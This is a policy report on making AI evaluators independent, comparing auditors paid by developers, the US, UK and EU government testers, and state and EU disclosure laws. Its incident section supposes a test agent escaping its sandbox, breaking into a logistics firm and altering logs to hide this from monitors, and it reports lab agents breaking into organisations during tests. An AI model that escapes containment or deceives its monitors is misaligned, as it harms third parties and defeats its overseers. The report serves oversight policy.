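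A lenient auditor is harder to catch in AI because there is no pass mark and there are few companies. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit helped expose the false reports. Five AI companies would produce too few results for such a pattern to stand out.

One remedy is to separate measuring from judging. The auditor would publish the number of break-ins, the test conditions and any doubts about the test, and a public body would decide whether the risk was acceptable. That body would still need a good standard. Two 737 MAX planes crashed after the model had passed the official process, so a standard designed for older technology can give false reassurance about newer technology.

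### If Heron's developer hires the auditor

Under the accord, Heron's developer could pick an audit firm, agree a one-year contract and decide at the end whether to renew it. The accord does not require anyone else to choose the firm, set its fee or repeat its tests. This arrangement has the main weaknesses of Gujarat's old system, and it also lacks an equivalent of the pollution board to receive the report.

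The 29% figure from Gujarat can't be used to predict how many of the auditor's findings would be false, because it comes from cheap, routine audits of small and medium-sized factories, and the pollution board seldom did more than glance at the reports. A well-known AI auditor would risk more by inventing a result. It would be more likely to choose a narrow set of tests, read unclear evidence generously or describe serious problems mildly, all of which are harder to detect than an invented number.

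The developer could reduce the pressure voluntarily. It could let an outside body choose the auditor, sign a three-year contract it could not cancel over an unfavourable report, and pay the whole fee into an independent account at the start. It could also promise a second assessor enough access to repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

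Financial auditing in the United States is a compromise. Public companies still hire their own auditors, but since 2002 a nonprofit has overseen those auditors and can investigate and fine them. This makes a dishonest auditor more likely to be caught and increases what it loses if it is, but an honest auditor can still lose the client. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market in which the audited company did not hire its auditor directly. Taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers would therefore go further than most industries have, on the evidence of one good trial.

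## Can a government tester be protected from budget cuts and political pressure?

A government tester has no client to lose, so it escapes the pressure that made Gujarat's old auditors lenient. But it faces pressure from the politicians who fund it and choose its head. CAISI has had a small budget, three heads in four months and, reportedly, an order to stop publishing. These problems could come from how the United States set up this center, or they could affect any government tester.

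The European comparisons suggest that this weakness is common but especially severe in the United States. UK AISI has hardly more legal protection than CAISI, and has done better mainly because British governments have chosen to support it. The EU AI Office has a firm basis in law, but it is part of the European Commission, a political body with many other interests.

### Five points of dependence

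A government tester can depend on other people for five things:

- the money it receives each year
- the appointment and dismissal of its head
- the choice of what to test
- permission to publish
- access to models, if developers can withdraw it

Protecting a government tester's funding, its director's job or its access to models does little to protect the other two. A tester with guaranteed funding can still lose its director within a week, and it may have no models to test even if the director's job is secure.

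| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | Up to $10 million from Congress, plus a loan that covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026 | £60 million a year planned until 2029/30, which ministers can revise | A share of the Commission's budget, voted yearly within a seven-year plan |
| Head | The administration appoints and removes | The government appoints, with no term set in law | A Commission official whom the Commission can reassign |
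| Choice of tests | The administration sets priorities | Ministers set the focus | The AI Act sets the grounds, and independent experts can raise alerts |
| Publication | Officials can stop it | Frequent in practice, but with no legal guarantee | No duty to publish evaluations |
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary | A legal right, backed by fines |

### Britain's institute

UK AISI's largest advantage is money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. That is a cut of about 9%, then three years with no increase for inflation. But managers who know their budget until 2030 can hire people for long projects, which CAISI's managers cannot safely do. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and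 access agreements with the major developers.

The plan does not bind later governments. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham disbanded DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, called 12 months of reorganisation "an eternity in AI" and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. The minister who replied confirmed the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, but the article reports no figure for the institute.

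The move put Britain's tester closer to the head of government than CAISI is, even after the reported changes at the White House. This may help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister quickly, but it also gives the prime minister's staff an easy way to influence the institute. The two already share a senior figure, Jade Leung, whom the government made vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

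The institute's leadership also changed in 2026. Early in the year its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Nobody has reported a dismissal there like that of Collin Burns, who headed CAISSI for four days in April, but no statute would prevent one.

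Ministers have already changed the institute's focus without legislation. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its new name at a security conference in Munich on February 14, 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Howard Lutnick made a similar change to the American center four months later. UK AISI kept testing whether models misbehave without being asked to, so its work narrowed less than critics of such changes might fear.

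The institute's freedom to publish also depends on ministers. It has published a report on its own accident and results that embarrassed developers, which suggests that ministers have given it considerable freedom. However, they could take that freedom away as quickly as American officials reportedly did.

UK AISI's weakest point is access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, concluded in July that UK AISI had excellent technical staff but still relied on companies' cooperation and had little connection to any regulator. It called for a separate regulator that could compel access and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Because UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation, it must stay on good terms with them while politicians debate how strictly to control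 them, which *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes as treading "a delicate path".

The American government can cut off British access too. As worded, the June export-control letter to Anthropic covered British officials. In October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers "and the US Government", but did not explain what the American government had done. A British tester cannot be fully independent of the American government when nearly all the companies it tests are American, even if Britain funds it generously.

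### Britain's unfulfilled plan for a law

The previous government intended to give the institute more distance from ministers. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that Kyle told technology executives, soon after taking office in 2024, that a coming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body. Such bodies do public work without a minister running them day to day.

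Ministers later did not repeat that promise. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, minister Feryal Clark said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in the House of Lords in October 2025. Asked about voluntary commitments in May 2026, another minister pointed to existing rules and new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief.

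The Burnham government has shown more interest in legislation, though of a different kind. In September it declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The main proposals it announced in October would use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services and improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. These reports could give UK AISI more to investigate, but the proposals would not settle who can dismiss its head or stop its publications.

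### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office within its digital policy department by a decision of January 2024. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists it with the British and American institutes as a member of an international network of government testers. Unlike those institutes, it also carries out the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. Abolishing that role would require a new EU law, agreed by the European Parliament and the member states.

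The act also protects the office's access to models. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can fine a developer that refuses. A developer can refuse to give CAISI or UK AISI access to its next model, but it could avoid the AI Office only by keeping the model off the European market. This puts the AI Office in a much better position than the other two, although a developer's threat to withdraw a model still has some force if European businesses and governments depend on it.

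Independent experts have a limited say in what the office examines. Under the act, a scientific panel can warn the office about a model the panel considers dangerous. That warning can lead to an evaluation, but the panel cannot order one. The act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and does not require it to publish its evaluations, so the office could test a model thoroughly and tell the public very little.

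In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125. That total is not comparable with UK AISI's similar figure because it includes lawyers, economists and policy staff. Only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety, and others fund research and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The office can hire outside experts to carry out evaluations, which would ease the shortage of testers but make it depend on the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

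The office's main political weakness is that it is not separate from the Commission. The commissioners responsible for enforcing the AI Act also negotiate trade with the United States and try to attract AI investment. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Three months later, with the technology industry also pressing for lighter rules, the Commission proposed delaying the act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI.

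That proposal is weak evidence that politics has affected the office's testing. The delay mainly concerned other parts of the act, and the proposal would also have given the AI Office more responsibility for some products built on general-purpose models. But the proposal shows that the Commission will reconsider AI rules when its economic priorities change. A commissioner worried about a trade dispute could ask the office to postpone an awkward evaluation without changing any law.

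### What a founding statute would change

Several bills in Congress would give CAISSI a basis in law, which FedScoop notes it has never had. The table gives each bill's latest status from congressional documents and bill trackers, including LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
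| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved unanimously by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Establish the center in law, authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029 and have it certify outside auditors | Draft, later the source of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Set up licensed outside verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee |
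| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Put federal AI standards and testing into law | Introduced February 26, 2026; in committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Establish the center within NIST, with other measures on AI research | Introduced April 27, 2026; in committee |

H.R. 9363 has gone furthest, and its text shows that a founding statute may achieve little by itself. In the June 16 version, before the committee amended it, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Developers would still choose whether to give the center access. The director "may" publish evaluations, but the center would need a developer's consent to make public anything that developer had given it (House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)).

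The bill also bars every level of government from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This clause could encourage companies to share more. But if Heron's developer lent the model to the center, and the center found that Heron could break into hospital networks, a regulator might have to prove the danger from other evidence before acting. The clause could also conflict with the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, unless Congress made clear which law prevailed.

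Some provisions would help. The administration would have to include the director in any White House process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would fix a problem from the summer, when CAISSI had only a peripheral role in decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The Commerce Secretary would also have to appoint a director within three months and report each year to Congress on the center's budget and priorities.

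A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the center or replacing its mission by announcement, but the center would then depend on Congress to keep its legal duties current. Members have already voted in committee to add a duty to assess AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, according to the House Science Committee. That is a sensible subject, but future members could add duties that target a company they disliked. H.R. 9363 would also expire after five years, so the center would need Congress to renew it just when its findings might be unwelcome.

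### A fixed term for the director

A fixed term would reduce the risk that a director loses the job over one report. None of the three testers has a director whose term is protected by law, so there is no direct evidence of how well this would work at an AI institute. The protection would depend on whether the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A rule that allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect would protect a director better, though a US president might challenge it as an unconstitutional limit on executive power.

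A fixed term for the director also gives no protection while the post is empty. CAISI has had only an acting director since July, and an administration that wanted a compliant center could keep it that way for years. Congress could reduce this danger by having a senior career official automatically fill the post whenever it falls vacant.

The remedy makes the tester depend heavily on one appointment. If a president chose a director who was too close to the industry, the next president could not correct the mistake until the term ended. Requiring Senate confirmation would check that choice, but it would also let senators keep the post empty.

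### Multi-year money and the $84 million estimate

CAISI has supporters in Congress, the White House and the AI industry. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supports authorising more than $20 million a year for the center, according to Roll Call. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, as FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports. OpenAI also requested more money for the center as part of its call to strengthen it, according to ABC News. That request is evidence that a leading developer does not regard government testing as a serious burden, but OpenAI risks little by making it, since the center cannot block a release.

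This support has not yet produced the money. The House version of the fiscal 2027 spending bill would cut NIST's budget by $160 million to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The center could still receive an increase, but it would have to compete with NIST's other laboratories for a share of a smaller total.

It is harder to determine how much money the center needs than whether it needs more. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of H.R. 9363, proposed raising the center's authorisation to $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure. The most detailed public estimate is IFP's calculation that a fully equipped center would need $84 million a year.

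IFP divides the technical and policy work into four parts:

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52 million. IFP then adds leaders and support staff, 10% for overheads, and finally 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Its figure of $350,000 per employee is a flat salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs. IFP acknowledges that the single rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff, who can earn far more in industry.

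The assumption about computing is the easiest to question. Contracts and computing add 18% to the cost of staff and overheads, so staff and overheads make up about $71 million of the $84 million total ($84 million ÷ 1.18). Computing, at 8% of that $71 million, comes to $5.7 million. This would pay for about 34,000 attempts at UK AISI's Zero Energy network at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, which is plenty for tests of that kind. It might not be enough if the center wanted to retrain large models to uncover hidden abilities, or if newer models needed much longer runs.

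Multi-year funding would protect the center from an annual fight over its budget. Congress could appropriate five years' funding at once, or $420 million at IFP's estimate. But the center would then depend on a forecast of what testing will cost years later, when a test can become too easy within months. It would also still depend on officials to release the money. The present appropriation is for "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

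IFP also suggests that Commerce officials could give the center more money without Congress, because they have discretion over roughly 70% of NIST's main research account. That would be the fastest way to expand the center, but it would also make the center more dependent on the administration, because officials could later take the money away.

### A levy on developers

A levy could pay for the center without using general taxation. The FRONTIER Act would provide a possible list of payers, because it places extra duties on very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion, according to PolicyRisk. Suppose that five developers qualify and share the $84 million equally:

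$84 million ÷ 5 = $16.8 million each

For a developer with revenue of exactly $5 billion, the levy would be about 0.34% of revenue. The companies could easily afford it.

Charging by revenue would seem fairer than charging equal shares, but it could make the center depend on one company. Suppose four of the five companies have revenue of $5 billion each and the fifth, a technology giant with many other businesses, has $380 billion. Their combined revenue is $400 billion, so a levy of 0.021% would cover the center's budget. The four smaller companies would pay $1.05 million each and the giant $79.8 million, or 95% of the total. If the giant won a court case against the levy, or stopped developing frontier models, the center would lose nearly all its funding. With equal shares, it would lose a fifth if one company left, and a reserve worth a year's spending would give Congress time to respond.

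Unlike a developer that hires its own auditor, companies paying a compulsory levy could not choose the tester or withhold the fee after a bad report. In that respect, the levy resembles the central pool that paid Gujarat's reformed auditors. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a related arrangement for private evaluators, in which an independent clearinghouse would accredit and fund them (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)).

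It is also safer than donations. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships that the government cannot easily offer, but a developer could stop giving at any time. The foundation's money should not pay for tests of its donors' models.

The levy would free the center from yearly appropriations only if the law let the center spend the receipts directly. If the money went to the Treasury first, Congress would still decide each year how much to pass on. The levy would also give developers a reason to lobby over the center's work. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Congress must renew that program every five years, after the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. AI developers could use similar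 negotiations to ask for faster or narrower tests.

### A deadline for publication

A duty to publish would address the June order to stop publishing, which none of these remedies would have prevented. Congress could require the center to release each result within, say, 60 days of a model's launch, along with the test conditions and the state of the safeguards. Officials could delay details that would help an attacker, but would have to announce the delay and tell a congressional committee the reason.

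The deadline should be counted from the model's launch. If it were counted from the end of the evaluation, officials could avoid it by never declaring an evaluation finished. The duty should also apply equally to American and foreign models. Otherwise the center could meet it with more of the reports it already publishes on Chinese systems.

A duty to publish would free the center from needing officials' permission, but it would also make the center depend more on developers' goodwill as long as access stays voluntary. A company that knows the results will become public may refuse to lend its model. Some would probably accept, since UK AISI regularly publishes its findings and still has agreements with the major developers, but the companies with the worst results are the most likely to refuse. A duty to publish therefore works best with a right of access like the one in the AI Act, which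 would itself serve the public better if the results had to be published.

As drafted, H.R. 9363 would make such a duty hard to carry out. The bill protects information that a developer provides, and it is unclear whether that includes a score the center got from testing a borrowed model. Congress could solve this by stating that the center owns its measurements, while a developer's documents and trade secrets remain confidential.

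### Testing shared between countries

If several countries tested the same model, no single government could suppress all the results. American officials could stop CAISSI's report, but UK AISI could still publish its own. Part of this system already exists. Belfield lists ten countries and the EU as members of the network in 2024. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, weeks after the reported order. H.R. 9363 would let the American institute's director share information and exchange staff with such institutes, except those of foreign adversaries.

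Belfield proposes to develop the network into an International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Its members would start with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards, and eventually inspect one another's data centres to check compliance. Countries that refused would lose access to the most advanced AI chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The plan depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous computing power. If developers learned to build them with far fewer chips, losing access would be a much weaker threat.

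A looser arrangement could begin sooner. Two or three institutes could run the same test separately and agree in advance that each may publish its own result. They would need secure ways to share models. Small institutes would probably rely on larger ones' test designs, so a flaw in one design could mislead them all.

Shared testing would make each institute less dependent on its own ministers but more dependent on the government with power over the developers, which for most frontier models is the United States. An export-control order like the one in June could end foreign testing of an American model within hours, just when an outside result would be most valuable. Foreign institutes could protect themselves only partly, by obtaining a treaty right to test or by using a law like the AI Act to make access a condition of selling in their markets.

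## What the law makes companies disclose, and who can act on it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that can force a company to hand over what its own tests found, even when no government tester has seen the model. All four laws leave most of the testing to the developer, so their value to the public depends on which facts a company must disclose, who receives them and what the recipient can do about them.

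### The four laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, but many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

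The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how developers can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and companies that have not must satisfy the Commission another way.

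The table shows how the laws treat the largest developers. The American entries are based on the statutes, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, a version the General Assembly published before final passage.

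| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | No, starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the company must publish | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests at release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of its framework and risk reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
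| What it may redact | Trade secrets and anything that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial and security information |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office |
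| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. Most of their duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The amount of computing is easy to check against a company's records but is only a rough guide to danger. A developer that trains more efficiently could build a leading model below that threshold, and none of the three laws would treat it as a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting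 by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. These summaries can leave out a lot. The developer of Heron, the invented model that broke into fourteen of twenty simulated networks, might satisfy the law by reporting only that the model's hacking ability had "substantially improved". It could not knowingly report nine break-ins instead of fourteen, because all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if an automated grader had miscounted and the company reasonably believed the count, the exception for good-faith statements would protect it.

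Each company decides what to redact. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, so officials can read them but the public can't.

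### Following a policy or meeting a standard

The state laws mainly require developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Before these laws, a developer that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment, but in California it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

The company still writes the promise that the state enforces. If Heron's framework ruled out releasing any model that breaks into more than ten of the twenty networks, releasing Heron would break the law. A vaguer promise would be much harder for the attorney general to enforce. The company could also raise its limit from ten to fifteen. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, possibly after Heron's release.

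Making promises enforceable can therefore lead companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues had already found much vague wording in companies' 2025 frameworks, when breaking them carried no penalty of this kind. New York's act works against this by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", and it lets the state office consider further reporting and publication rules. Publication also lets critics compare frameworks and point out the vague ones.

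Under an outside standard, a legislature or regulator decides what is acceptable, and a company cannot avoid the standard by weakening its own policy. Gujarat's pollution limits worked this way. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts that bill's testing regime with SB 53, under which developers explain their own methods for assessing and reducing risks.

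Setting an outside standard requires knowing where the limit should be, and no regulator has established how many simulated networks a model may safely break into. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents California's approach as a way to build up evidence for later regulation. That is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure, but disclosure serves this purpose only if the evidence reaches people who can use it. Much of the most useful material, including the incident reports, goes to state officials in confidence.

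The EU combines the two approaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as a loss of control over a model. The code of practice lets each signatory write its own framework and choose how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can decide that the framework doesn't meet the act's requirements. A developer could therefore break European law even if it faithfully followed its own framework. In California, a weak framework is lawful as long as it covers the ten required subjects and the company follows it.

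### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its framework and publication duties. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

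Within 30 days of receiving the Illinois audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Illinois's audit rules are stronger than the September accord, which sets no minimum for access and names no public recipient for the auditor's findings.

Illinois addresses some of the conflicts of interest that distorted Gujarat's audits. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The act does not provide for random assignment, rotation or repeat checks.

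The audit is also narrow in scope. An auditor could confirm that Heron's developer followed its framework without judging whether the framework was any good. The incident deadlines are in a separate section of the act, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident, unless the company committed to that reporting in its framework. The company can also redact the auditor's report before officials receive it, so the auditor may know about a problem that the attorney general cannot see.

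### An invented break-in under the four laws

Suppose all these duties have begun, and a large developer that has signed the EU code is running a hacking test on a model above the state thresholds. On day 0, the test agent gets out of its simulated network and into the real systems of a logistics firm. It copies customer records and causes $2 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. On day 5, the developer discovers the break-in and realises its own agent was responsible.

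Under the state laws, the company probably does not have to report this. It must report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
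- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A $2 million break-in is far below the damage threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is right that companies decide how, when and what to report in cases like this one.

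If the agent also altered its logs to hide the break-in from the company's monitors, that could be the fourth kind of incident. The laws exclude deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. The company would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it might sincerely conclude that it did not.

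If the company found both the break-in and the altered logs on day 5, and the incident qualifies, its deadlines are as follows.

| Law | What starts the clock | Latest day to report | What the public must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company discovers the critical safety incident | Day 20 | Anonymous totals in a yearly state report, the first due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York | The company determines that such an incident happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe it did | Day 8 | Anonymous totals in a yearly report, from 2028 |
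| Illinois | The company knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident happened | Day 8 | Anonymous totals in a yearly report, from 2029 |
| EU code | The company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Day 10 | Nothing about the individual case |

Some deadlines move if the company learns the facts in stages. Suppose it learns of the break-in on day 5 but finds the altered logs only on day 12. The New York and Illinois deadlines move to day 15, because until day 12 the company had no reason to think the incident met the definition. California's arguably moves to day 27. The European deadline stays at day 10, because the break-in alone is enough to start the clock.

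All three states also require companies to report emergencies within 24 hours. If the agent were still inside a hospital's systems on day 5 and lives were in immediate danger, the company would have to tell the police or another suitable authority by day 6. Like the ordinary deadlines, this rule applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

Under none of these laws does the reporting period start on day 0. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the company has the facts, which makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a formal conclusion. But a company that searches its records slowly can still report late without breaking the law.

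The state reporting rules also do not require the company to tell the logistics firm, though laws on data breaches or computer crime might, depending on what the agent took. The public would learn very little under any of the four laws, since the three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The exemption protects details that could help another attacker, but it also means that a customer reading California's yearly total could not tell which developer was responsible.

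### If the company says nothing

If the incident does not meet the statutory definition, the company can stay silent without breaking any of the state reporting rules. It might still violate its own framework if, for instance, it had promised to keep hacking tests off the internet or to disclose any break-in. A detailed framework could therefore cover incidents that the statute does not.

If the incident qualifies and the company hides it, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, but would first have to find out about it. The logistics firm could report the incident, because all three laws accept reports from the public. But its staff might not know that the intruder was an AI agent, and they probably could not show that the agent had deceived its developer, because that evidence would be in the developer's logs.

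A $1 million penalty is small for a large developer. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. A state could seek several penalties if it proved several violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. But a company that expected an honest report to delay a profitable model might still accept the financial risk.

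State officials can receive reports, pass them to other agencies and sue over violations, but these laws do not let them test a model or stop its release because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves before operating there, and both charge developers for the cost of administering the law. A larger levy of this kind could fund a federal tester, but the current charges pay for handling documents rather than testing models.

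The Commission has much stronger powers, including demanding documents, evaluating a model, and requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It is still uncertain whether the Commission will use them against a company that fails to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not formally reported an incident involving RubyGems, an online library of code for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

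Euractiv notes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. It does not mention break-ins as such. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary.

OpenAI may also have reported more than the law required, as Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. Requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry by their models into a real system would remove most of this doubt. It would also produce more reports of trivial cases, so regulators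 might want a short form for those.

### Purely internal models and tests

The state laws apply to some internal activity. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, before it has anything to sell. Its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the incident forms include a question about whether internal use was involved. But the company has to publish test results only when it makes a model available to others, and lending the model to an outside evaluator does not count. If Heron's developer never released it, the public might never see its test results.

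European law is less certain to cover internal tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests, and that lawyers have argued the exclusion puts such tests beyond the act's reach.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. This reading fits the purpose of the act. A model can escape its developer's control during testing, as the summer's incidents showed, so a duty to guard against loss of control would be much weaker if it began only at release.

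The lawyers' reading fits the structure of the act better. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation", built around placing products on the market, and that experts have reached no consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. The exclusion does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it is a poor fit for a test that the company believed it had sealed off from the internet.

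The answer may depend on which model the company was testing. If it already sold that model in Europe, it could hardly argue that the test came before the model reached the market. The Commission would have a harder case against a company whose research model never went on sale.

The summer's break-ins may lead to the first ruling on this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

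On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, so as of December 6 there was no formal case or fine.

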